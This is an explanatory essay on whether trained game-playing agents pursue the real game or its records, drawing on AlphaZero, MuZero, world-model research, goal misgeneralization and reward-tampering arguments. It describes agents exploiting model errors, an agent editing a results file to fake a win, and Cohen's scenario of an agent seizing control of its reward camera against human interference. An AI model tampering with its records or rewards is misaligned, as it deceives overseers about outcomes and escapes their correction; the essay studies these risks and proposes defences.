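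The second machine is not a problem for natural latents, because an independent game there has nothing in common with this game's log or screen. If the second machine were a backup that repeated every move, its memory would correctly count as one more record of the same position. Kosoy's theory can't make this distinction by location. Kosoy argues that the number of copies isn't even well defined, since a computer with thicker wires, or one that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, could also count as two. Under the monotonicity principle, one win anywhere makes up for every defeat elsewhere. The 2025 version would allow a loss function that also penalises defeats, but it still wouldn't depend on which machine ran the game.

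Imaginary games are a serious problem for the loss over computations. According to the 2025 post, it doesn't matter whether a computation happens in a brain, a supercomputer or the agent's own mind. A tic-tac-toe player that plans by trying every possible game from the empty board runs the rules through 131,184 wins for X before it makes a move, so its objective would be complete before the game began. The designer could make the loss refer to a game against one particular opponent program, so that a faithful simulation would have the same winner as the real match. That doesn't work for a human opponent, because nobody can specify a human's moves in advance as the output of a known program.

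The same theory handles the edited line checker best. The loss contains its own definition of tic-tac-toe, so a machine with nine winning lines is running a different program. The classifier can do equally well, because retraining uses the original labels, which were correct under the original rules. Natural latents need more care because the edit doesn't change the marks on the board, but the result byte, the log entry and the stroke on the screen all depend on the new code, so an objective about the *announced* result would change too.

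When the game moves to new hardware, de Blanc's requirement that φ depend only on the structure of the models is what the designer wants. If the new computer accepts the same moves and gives the same displays, the two models have the same structure and the objective carries over. Natural latents link the two computers through the moment of transfer, when both memories hold the position. The classifier's objective is less certain to carry over, because all its examples come from the old computer and fit "a win on the old computer" as well as "a win".

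A designer could combine the strengths of two proposals by wording the objective as "the position shared by this match's memory, log and screen has three Xs in one of these eight lines." The records identify which game the objective is about, and the list of lines defines winning. This wording gives the right result in all four cases, as long as someone updates the list of records when the game moves. It still fails if the player can rewrite all three records, so the designer must keep the player from changing at least one of them and have a rule for what to do when the records disagree.

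### What a developer can use now

Of the four proposals, only the classifier on the model's state gives a procedure that a developer could follow today to train a network. The developer trains a network to predict what follows from each move, labels some examples, trains a classifier on the first network's internal state, and uses the classifier's score to choose between moves. Each step is ordinary machine learning. In tic-tac-toe, a short script could label every reachable position correctly.

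De Blanc tested his search on models with four and five states. A developer can use the natural-latent conditions as a check by estimating from game data how well each record determines the position and whether the records share anything else. But Wentworth and Lorell give no procedure for making a network pursue the variable they describe. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is further from use. Its 2025 revision describes the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest gap, and nobody has yet proved how well an agent built on it could learn.

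The classifier can detect the position only if the model's state contains it, and a network trained to predict the screen may represent only the screen.

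## Choosing between a fixed rules engine and a learned world model

The surest way to get the position into a player's model is to write the model by hand. A *rules engine* is ordinary code that lists the legal moves in a position and computes the position each move leads to. The alternative is a *world model*, a network that learns to predict the results of an action. The choice matters because a player that plans ahead can compare possible futures only on facts its model contains.

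### Searching through positions

AlphaZero plans with a rules engine. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). To choose a move during training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations, each with four steps:

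1. Starting from the current position, the search picks the move with the highest score and repeats this from the next position, until it comes to a move it hasn't tried before.
2. The rules engine computes the position that this move leads to.
3. If the game is over, the engine scores it −1, 0 or +1. Otherwise the network estimates its value.
4. The search adds the result to the running average for every move on the path.

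The score in the first step favours moves that have done well, that the network considers likely, or that the search has rarely tried. For a move a in position s, it has the form

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average result so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

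Suppose X has the top left and top middle squares, O has the centre and bottom right, and it is X's turn. The engine lists the five empty squares, and an untrained network might give each a probability of 0.2. If the first simulation tries the top right, the engine finds three Xs in a line and scores the game +1. With c at 1.25, the search tries that square 18 times in a row before it tries another.

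With a fixed rules engine, every node in the search tree is a position and every plan is a sequence of legal moves. Changing the result byte to 1 is not a legal move, so no plan can contain it. In the earlier example of the drawn game, a bug lets the player overwrite that byte as it fills the last square. The engine still lists only one move, the bottom-right square, and the search finds a draw.

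### Searching through hidden states

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, has no rules engine inside its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replace it with three learned functions:

- The *representation* function h turns recent boards or screen images into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
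- The *dynamics* function g takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
- The *prediction* function f gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

MuZero's search works much like AlphaZero's, but its nodes are hidden states instead of positions. AlphaZero uses the game's rules to exclude illegal moves and to stop the search when a game ends. MuZero checks legality only at the root of the tree. Below the root, its search can try illegal moves and continue past the end of the game.

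To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of a real game, feeds the same moves through its model for five steps, and compares the predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ_k [ ℓ_r(u_(t+k), r^k) + ℓ_v(z_(t+k), v^k) + ℓ_p(π_(t+k), p^k) ]

Here u is the reward MuZero observed, z is the eventual result (or an estimate of it), π is the move probabilities the search produced, and each ℓ measures an error. The loss also includes a small penalty for large weights. No term in the loss requires the hidden state to match the board, so the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules", as Schrittwieser and colleagues put it.

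MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess), slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. So a developer gives up little or no playing strength by keeping a rules engine for board games. A learned model is more useful when nobody can write down the rules.

### Models that agree only about value

A model can be good enough for planning and still get most facts wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, a model implies an updated value

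T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

This update is the expected reward for the policy's next action A, plus the value of the next state S′, discounted by γ. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every combination of policy and value function, even if they differ in every other way.

Adding policies or value functions to the sets leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions and nine squares, so if the rewards are known, a bound proved by Grimm and colleagues implies that nine independent policies and 5,478 independent value functions are enough to identify the true transitions. MuZero's training is much less demanding, since it compares the model only with games that MuZero has played. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that a simplified version of MuZero's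 loss puts an upper limit on a form of value-equivalence error, and a later study, *What model does MuZero learn?*, uses this result to explain how MuZero's training relates to value equivalence.

A value-equivalent model can use one hidden state for a win in the top row and a win on a diagonal, because both give a reward of 1 and end the game. That merger is harmless, but if the reward comes from the result byte, the model can also merge an honest win with a draw whose byte has been overwritten, for the same reason. If the reward comes from the official position instead, the model can ignore the byte. The hidden state doesn't have to preserve the difference between the game and its record in either case, so a developer who wants to define an objective in terms of "the position" may find no separate representation of it in the model.

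### What the hidden state turned out to contain

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the real ones. The predictions were nearly exact for short sequences, but the errors grew with length, even when the agent chose the actions itself. The errors were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

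He and colleagues then removed the policy network's guidance, so the search treated all actions as equally promising. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The guidance normally keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate. This suggests that a MuZero player that has never overwritten the result byte would be bad at predicting what happens if it does, while one that often overwrote it in training could predict the reward well.

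Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, looked at the hidden states more directly. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, together with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate in familiar positions and stayed fairly accurate for a few moves of lookahead, but blurred after about twenty. The Atari pictures were worse, with small moving objects missing and displayed scores that tended to blur as the model looked further ahead.

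This is weaker evidence about ordinary MuZero than it may seem, because training with a decoder pushes hidden states to preserve the picture. The decoder had no significant effect on overall playing strength, so a hidden state can represent the board without making the program much weaker, but this doesn't show whether it would do so without a decoder. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that in MountainCar, a simple driving task, the hidden states grouped together situations that were a few actions apart and had similar values.

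The decoder also showed that some positions in MuZero's plans could not occur in Gomoku. One search tree included a stone placed on an occupied point and moves made after the game had ended. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Over 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so these mistakes did little harm to MuZero's play.

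### A controller that found the model's errors

A year before MuZero, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) described a player that exploited a learned model. The player had to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters in a level of the shooting game Doom. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. From 10,000 games of random play, one network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model.

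In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing, or that made fireballs disappear as they formed. The real game has no such moves. The outcome depended on the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its predictions are:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
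| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, this was partly due to the model itself, because the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Raising the temperature helped by adding randomness, which made the model's errors harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the imagined game too difficult to learn from.

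Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller could see the model's hidden states, which they compare to having access to the memory of the game engine. During training, those hidden states were the only record of the game, and the controller learned to steer them with ordinary moves. This trick failed in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the accurate heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The case is good evidence that training favours whatever succeeds in the model, but it gives no reason to think the controller would interfere with a real computer.

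There is a general reason to expect such failures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model T′ exploitable, relative to the true one T, if some pair of policies satisfies

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. In other words, the model prefers the policy that is really worse. If policies can vary with the time step, this happens for every pair of models, unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. The theorem proves that a misleading pair of policies exists, not that a planner will find it. The paper also defines a more tolerant version of exploitation and derives how far ahead an agent can safely plan without it. A correct rules engine has no such pair, because its transitions are the true ones.

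### World models in 2025 and 2026

Learned models have improved much since the Doom experiment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe Dreamer 4, which learned to predict Minecraft video from 2,541 hours of recordings. They then trained a policy by reinforcement learning inside the model, without any contact with the game. In 1,000 real one-hour games, the policy made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds by learning from recorded data alone. Training inside the model improved the policy's results.

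Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the model, where 14 of 16 tasks worked, compared with five for the best earlier model they tested. Dreamer 4's inventory display was still unreliable, with items that were sometimes unclear or changed over time. These errors matter because the inventory shows what the player owns. The reward is also learned, and is computed from the model's representation of the video, so the agent could in principle be rewarded for an imagined diamond that the game would never have provided.

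Several features of the design make this less likely:

- A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy that imitates human players.
- The predictions have no access to information about the task, so only actions can influence the imagined future.
- The model learns its predictions from ordinary footage, not from a selection of successes, which would make it too optimistic.

If a policy improves in the model and then does well in the real game, the hidden state contains something useful for control. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) cautions that this success doesn't make the hidden state's meaning clear.

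Robotics researchers still encounter the Doom problem. According to *WoVR* (2026), errors build up over long imagined sequences until the model shows a robot succeeding when it would have failed, and training then pushes the policy towards the false success. WoVR starts some imagined sequences near decisive moments, so the model has less to predict. *HaWMPO* (2026) reduces the reward for stretches that the model has badly hallucinated. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes another method, which keeps retraining the model on the updated policy's behaviour because a fixed model fails most often in the situations the updated policy visits. These methods make the model's errors harder to exploit, but the model remains inexact.

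### Playing through a computer

A general agent built on a large language model can play tic-tac-toe by clicking, typing and running commands. It has learned about files, programs and displays from its training text, as well as about games, so it can describe both the plan "play the bottom right square" and the plan "open the results file and change the 3 to a 1".

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes WebDreamer, a planning method for these agents. The agent proposes three actions, and for each one a language model imagines three continuations, predicting in words how the computer's state will change. A language model then scores each continuation ten times, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. The agent carries out the action with the highest average score. The paper reports that agents that already have tutorials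 gain little from this procedure, but it shows how the machine itself can become part of a plan.

In the drawn game, each proposed action would receive 30 scores. If the edit is among the three proposals, every score for the honest move is 0, and the third proposal does no better than the edit, the agent will edit the file even if only one of the edit's 30 scores counts it as a success. So the wording of the question to the scorer matters a great deal. Asking "Has X won by legal moves?" should exclude the edit, while asking "Does the page show a win for X?" encourages the scorer to count it as a success.

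An agent that can describe tampering can also recognise and reject it, which AlphaZero can't do. A developer who wants the language model's other abilities could let it talk freely about the game but give it an interface that accepts only the number of an empty square. The model could still mention the results file in its plans, but it couldn't edit the file through its output.

### What a fixed engine guarantees

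The case for a fixed engine is that the player's choice depends on the machine only through the position. In the notation used for encodings, if p is the physical state, then

move = search(E(p))

with E(p) including whatever history the rules and the network need. Two machine states that hold the same position lead to the same search, up to any deliberate randomness. The search cannot prefer a future in which the byte is false, because it has no way to tell that future from one in which the byte is true. This follows from the code, so it holds in situations that nobody has tested, as long as the machine runs the code as written.

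The guarantee covers what AlphaZero searches, but not everything its network has absorbed. In chess most simulations stop before the game ends, and the network supplies the value. It learns by reducing

(z − v)² − π · log p

where z is the result of a training game, v and p are the network's value and move probabilities, and π is again the search's move probabilities. (The full loss has a small penalty on the weights here too.) If z comes from a faulty record, v will reflect the fault. Suppose that opening in the top left corner sets a hidden flag, which makes the training code record drawn games as wins for X. The network will learn to overvalue positions that follow from that opening, and the search will tend to choose it. No plan mentions the flag, yet a record has shaped the play. In tic-tac-toe a thorough search would reach the end of every game, where a correct engine would score the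 draws properly. In chess it could not.

AlphaZero's training included a mild version of this. Silver and colleagues stopped chess games that exceeded a maximum length and counted them as draws, and the network's inputs include the number of moves played. The network could therefore have learned that a position late in a long game is worth about zero because of the training program's length limit, rather than the rules of chess.

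The engine's rules also have to stay fixed, and the search has to start from the correct position. If someone adds a ninth winning line to the engine's code, the search will plan for a different game. If the board in memory is wrong, the search will plan from a position that doesn't match the official record. The search also doesn't model what a legal move does to the hardware. In the Texas five-in-a-row tournament, for example, a distant move crashed the opposing program.

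The guarantee ends when a developer replaces the engine with a learned model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies the source of the model, not the search, as the key difference between AlphaZero and MuZero. Suppose a MuZero player has ten outputs, one for each of the nine squares and one for the write to the byte, and is trained on rewards that the byte determines. After enough games, its dynamics function will predict a reward of 1 for the write, and its search will choose the write on a drawn board. The player doesn't need any concept of memory to do this. AlphaZero and MuZero play board games about equally well, so the developer couldn't tell from results alone that the change had removed a safeguard.

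The table compares four designs. Here, "record" means anything that represents the game state, such as the result byte or the display.

| Design | Can a plan mention the record? | Can the evaluation depend on it? | Can the output reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero: fixed engine, learned evaluation | No, every node is a position | Yes, at unfinished positions, if a faulty record affected training | Only through side effects of legal moves |
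| MuZero: model trained on reward, value and policy | Implicitly, if the record affected the rewards in training | Yes, it learns from observed rewards | If the list of actions allows it |
| Dreamer 4: model trained on video | Yes, if the record is visible on the screen | Yes, the learned reward reads predicted video | If the mouse and keyboard can change it |
| Language-model agent using a computer | Yes, in words | Yes, depending on what the scorer counts as success | If the agent has permission to change it |

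## Checking whether training ever separates the game from its record

Even AlphaZero, which plans only over positions, learns its evaluation from recorded results. Some of the player's behaviour comes from training data whichever planner a developer chooses, so it matters how often the game and its records disagreed in those data.

The developer of the tic-tac-toe program can go back through the training games and compute all five candidate objectives for each: the result worked out from the accepted moves, the result byte, the reward number, the log line and the screen. These make ten pairs. If the two candidates in a pair agree in all of a million games, the developer can't tell from those games which one the player learned, and another million of the same kind wouldn't help.

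The outcome then depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Researchers disagree mainly about whether this bias favours the game or the record.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) presents the problem as a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and a reinforcement-learning agent receives that number as its reward. The magic box rules out the usual worry that the developer has measured the wrong thing.

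Two explanations fit every reward the agent has received: the reward is either the number on the box (the *distal* model) or the number the camera records (the *proximal* model). The agent can test them by placing a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. As Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the reward will then match the paper, which refutes the distal model. Training never included a case like this, where the two models predict different rewards. After the test, the agent tries to control what the camera records.

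The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
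4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest, if winning is possible.

The last two assumptions are needed for Cohen's catastrophic conclusion, in which the agent secures its camera against all human interference. The first four are enough for the agent to run the experiment, but they don't always hold. In one of Cohen's examples, an agent thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. If each reward is at most 1, the agent can expect to gain at most about five billionths of a reward by testing the unlikely hypothesis, so it shouldn't run the test.

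Cohen also thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win at chess" is much simpler than a model with a planet, a computer simulating a game, and a process on that computer that judges who won. A program that can only move pieces would also struggle to test the more complicated model. But an agent whose work requires it to understand computers and cameras already has most of that model, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. Perfect agreement between the game and its record in training is therefore more reassuring for AlphaZero than for a language-model agent that plays through a web browser.

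### Does reward become the objective?

Cohen assumes an agent that tries to maximise reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained networks mostly will not do this. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. This definition therefore relies on a case where the agent can have one without the other.

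Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a developer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot was probably processing information about trash and bins when it was rewarded, so training strengthens the computations it uses to handle trash. The robot may later learn that the button changes its network, but by then it has formed habits of putting trash in bins. Pressing the button itself would only make the robot more likely to press it again, which wouldn't help it put trash in the bin.

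Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. This is a good argument, but it only removes one reason to expect an objective about the reward number, without giving a reason to expect one about the position. For that, Turner relies on a claim about inductive bias, that training builds on what a network already computes, and networks usually compute things about the task before anything about reward.

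Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment. That leaves out MuZero, whose search is designed to find moves with high predicted reward.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen responds to Turner's essay by suggesting that we avoid the word "reward". An agent that faces one new video game after another must learn what counts as success in each from something it observes, such as the score. It may be able to interfere with that observation, whatever we call it. Cohen also doubts that a system could become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to.

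Cohen thinks the disagreement about chess is mostly verbal. He would say that the program believes its reward comes from winning, and others would say that it just wants to win. The two views differ more about systems that have to keep discovering what their task is. Turner's account seems to fit a tic-tac-toe network with frozen weights better, because the network never has to do that. Cohen's fits an assistant that has to use each new user's feedback to work out what they want.

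### The memory cell

The same issue arises in supervised learning. In the discussion under *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai gives the example of a network that values a low number in the memory cell storing its loss. In a variant from the same discussion, the network tries to reduce the difference between its output and the value in the cell that holds the training label, the answer that training treats as correct. Either network gives good answers while it knows little about computers. Once it knows more, it might output a string that exploits a flaw in the code that processes its answers, take over the machine and overwrite the cell.

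The commenter who found this very unlikely compared the memory cell to DNA. Evolution selects animals for spreading their DNA, but animals try to do things like avoid pain, because pain is easy to detect and specifying "spread your DNA" takes a complex model of the world. Wei Dai had argued that an objective about the cell would fit the training signal better, and another commenter gave labelling errors as the reason. When a label is wrong, the cell holds the wrong label too, so an objective about the cell fits every example.

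We can compare the two positions by counting bits. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there are 1,000,000 training episodes and the record is wrong in 1 out of 10,000, which makes 100 errors. If a learner explains the rewards by the position, it has to list those 100 episodes as exceptions. With N episodes and an error rate of ε, the list takes about

N × [−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)] ≈ 1,470 bits

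The part in brackets is the *binary entropy*, the average number of bits needed per episode to say whether it is an exception. Explaining the rewards by the record requires no list of exceptions, but the learner must specify the record, which may involve describing the machine. This explanation is shorter only if specifying the record takes fewer than 1,470 bits more than specifying the position.

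That is 184 bytes, or about two lines of ordinary text, which is far too little to describe a computer from scratch. But a system that already has a detailed model of the computer only has to specify a memory cell, and an address in 16 gigabytes of memory takes 34 bits. So the sceptical commenter could be right about a small network that models only its task, and Wei Dai could be right about a system that also models computers in detail.

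| Wrong records in a million episodes | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 100 | 1,470 |
| 10,000 | 80,800 |

If the record has no errors, the data fit both explanations equally well, and the one with the simpler description is preferred. If errors occur at a constant rate, the list of exceptions grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so with enough training it will become longer than any fixed-length description of the machine.

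This calculation overstates the danger for a player, because training doesn't literally search for the shortest explanation, and an error matters only if the player can act on it. Suppose random faults record one draw in 10,000 as a win, and nothing in the game predicts which one. A player that wants to win and a player that wants a recorded win will then choose the same moves, so the errors don't lead training to favor either. The full bit count applies to a network that predicts rewards and can see the record. For a player, the worrying errors are those it can predict or cause, such as an error triggered by an opening move that sets a hidden flag.

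The commenter who mentioned labelling errors also described how a network's goal could shift without them. Suppose a network starts with the right goal, pictured as a marker on its concept of "accurate answers". As it learns about itself, it forms another concept, "what the memory cell contains". Because the two always have the same value, the network connects them, and the marker then spreads to the memory cell or moves there completely. This could happen after training has ended, when there is no longer any training signal.

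The commenter considered this kind of misalignment realistic or even likely in advanced AIs, but described the marker's move itself as at least possible and probably dependent on the implementation. The story requires a system that keeps learning after deployment and whose goals can shift between concepts it has learned to associate. A tic-tac-toe network with frozen weights and no memory between games can't drift this way. Flawless training data don't protect a system that can, because the perfect match between the game and its record leads the system to connect the two.

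### What happened in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents learn when training is consistent with more than one objective. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, then played levels with the coin in a random place.

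The agents were still good at avoiding obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in a few per cent of the training levels, agents made this mistake much less often.

In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the agents later played levels with more keys than chests, they kept collecting keys they didn't need.

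These experiments show that a network can learn an unintended objective that training didn't rule out, and pursue it competently. They don't show whether a network would pursue a record, because the coin, the end of the level and the keys are all part of the game. "Go right" is also easy to follow from the picture on the screen, which fits the prediction that learned objectives will be simple and close to the input. If that prediction is right, a network is less likely to learn an objective about a hidden memory cell, but a player that learns from the screen is more likely to learn an objective about the screen.

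In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen discusses a similar example, a game in which a star is always on the right. He sees the mistake as a failure to keep two hypotheses open. When the star moves, a capable agent should try whichever hypothesis seems more plausible and change its behaviour if no reward arrives. He acknowledges that an agent can't do this if it no longer receives rewards after training.

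### Dretske's bacteria

Cohen borrowed the term "distal" from philosophers, who discuss a related puzzle called the problem of distal content. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Fred Dretske describes marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria towards magnetic north and downwards, away from surface water with too much oxygen for them. Southern bacteria have magnets that point the other way, so if someone moves them to the northern hemisphere, they swim up towards the surface and die.

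We could say that the magnets indicate oxygen-poor water and that after the move they are wrong. Or we could say that they only ever indicated the direction of the magnetic field, so they are still right and the bacteria are just unlucky. The two interpretations always agree in the bacteria's home waters.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose:

- Ruth Millikan asks which condition had to hold for the bacteria's response to help their ancestors survive. That condition is oxygen-poor water.
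- Karen Neander looks at what the mechanism itself evolved to respond to, which favours the magnetic field.
- Dretske thinks that such a simple mechanism leaves the question open. A system represents the more distant thing only if it can detect it in several ways and learn new ones, so that no fixed list of nearby signals explains its response.

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between descriptions that always apply together. If every small black dot in a frog's world is a fly, selection for catching flies is also selection for catching dots. Turner's example of the red goal makes much the same point.

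Applied to a trained player, Millikan's test picks out the record. The bacteria's survival depended on oxygen, but weights survive training because of the reward number, which is a record. Neander's test might pick out a pattern of pixels. Only Dretske's test could pick out the position, and only if the player can detect it in several ways, such as from the board, the log and the screen. Natural latents rely on a similar idea. The choice of test doesn't change which way the bacteria swim, but Dretske's suggests a useful way to train a player. If the player learns from several records that are each sometimes wrong, it has to work out the position to do well.

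### What behaviour in training can reveal

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer can predict an agent's choices in a new environment from complete data on its behaviour in the training environment. The paper generously assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent always chooses what it expects to give the most utility. It also assumes that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, so they have to consider every model that fits the data.

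One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose objective is for as many patients as possible to do well. Suppose some patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a good level. Two world models fit all the training data equally well. Under one, treatment 1 works for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

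Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. If the agent has no further information about the case, it won't choose d* when some alternative d satisfies

E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) > E_d*[Y | z] P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here z is the condition that will hold in the new environment, and P_d(z) is how often it held in training under decision d. The left side is a worst case for d, in which d would have earned nothing whenever z didn't hold. The right side is a best case for d*, in which d* would have earned 1. In the medical example, blood pressure was good for 40% of the training patients, which is too few to rule out either treatment.

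Let z be "the screen is wrong", d a move that really wins the game, and d* a move that only makes the screen show a win. As the share of training games with a wrong screen approaches zero, the left side approaches 0 and the right side approaches 1, so the observer can't rule out d*. Suppose instead that the screen sometimes fails by itself, and that in those games d always earned 1 and d* always earned 0. If p is the share of games with a failed screen, the condition becomes p > 1 − p, so the screen has to be wrong in more than half of all training games.

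The requirement is so strict because whatever makes the screen fail might also affect how the game goes. Another theorem covers agents that have also learned from experiments in which someone set z deliberately. The observer can then directly compare the average results of d and d* in those experiments, and 1 is greater than 0. So a developer gains more from deliberately altering some screens than from collecting games in which the screen happened to fail.

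A third theorem shows that if the agent learns that something about the screen will change, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

All three theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's utility, which is what the developer wants to find out here. Bellot and colleagues also discuss an agent that pursues a proxy, Y*, in place of Y. Without some assumption about how the two are related, the observer can infer nothing about the agent's choices elsewhere from its behaviour in training. In the medical example, suppose that Y* is 1 at least 90% of the time when Y is 1. The observer can then conclude only that the AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least −0.64, compared with −0.4 if the AI pursues Y itself and −1 if the observer knows nothing.

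These bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, however strange. Someone who expects networks to learn simple models can make more definite predictions, but those predictions depend on inductive bias as well as the agent's behaviour.

### Objectives beyond the legal moves

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post, takes the argument further. It objects to *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and to the wider habit of saying that a chess program "tries to win". After training, the program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, and it doesn't look for more games to win. Many objectives look like "trying to win" if we consider only legal chess moves, but few of them still look like that in the rest of the world. The post argues that there is no apparent mechanism by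 which training would produce one of those few. If anything, training discourages it, because neurons that represent the outside world don't help choose a move.

Someone at MIRI who had worked on *The Problem* replied that they had never heard anyone say that a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation. They thought that chess programs may well pursue goals but are safe because they have few possible outputs. A developer can list every possible output in advance and check that none is harmful, which is impossible for a general system. The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training environment matters more than the number of outputs. The author believed that a language model could learn to play chess well without acquiring any desire to win.

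The post is right that training on legal moves doesn't determine what an objective would be outside them. But a network may behave consistently in situations its training left open, as the CoinRun agents did when they kept running to the right. Those agents, though, still had the same controls and the same kind of picture as in training. A chess network that can receive only chess positions and output only chess moves has no way to act outside the game, so there may be no answer to what it would pursue there. That is enough to confine it, at least until somebody connects it to a system with more inputs and outputs.

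Checking the outputs in advance also has limits. The list of outputs must be finite, which it was not for the Texas five-in-a-row players, and the developer must know what each output does to the machine.

### Adding separating cases

If two candidate objectives never disagreed in training, the developer can add games in which they do. For example, to separate the position from the screen, the developer can use a game in which X can complete the top row by playing in the top right. If X plays in the bottom left instead, the developer's code draws a false stroke through three Xs, although the game isn't over. The reward depends only on the accepted moves, so a player that pursues the screen will earn less reward than one that pursues the position.

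Such a game can influence what the player learns only if the best move differs between the two objectives. A false stroke that appears after the last move makes no difference, because the player has nothing left to choose. The player also needs some way to recognise the false record. If it sees only the screen, it can't distinguish a false win from a real one, and the doctored games only add noise to its training. The developer should decide at random which games to doctor, so that the false strokes don't coincide with anything else in the game. The player itself never needs to be able to write to the screen.

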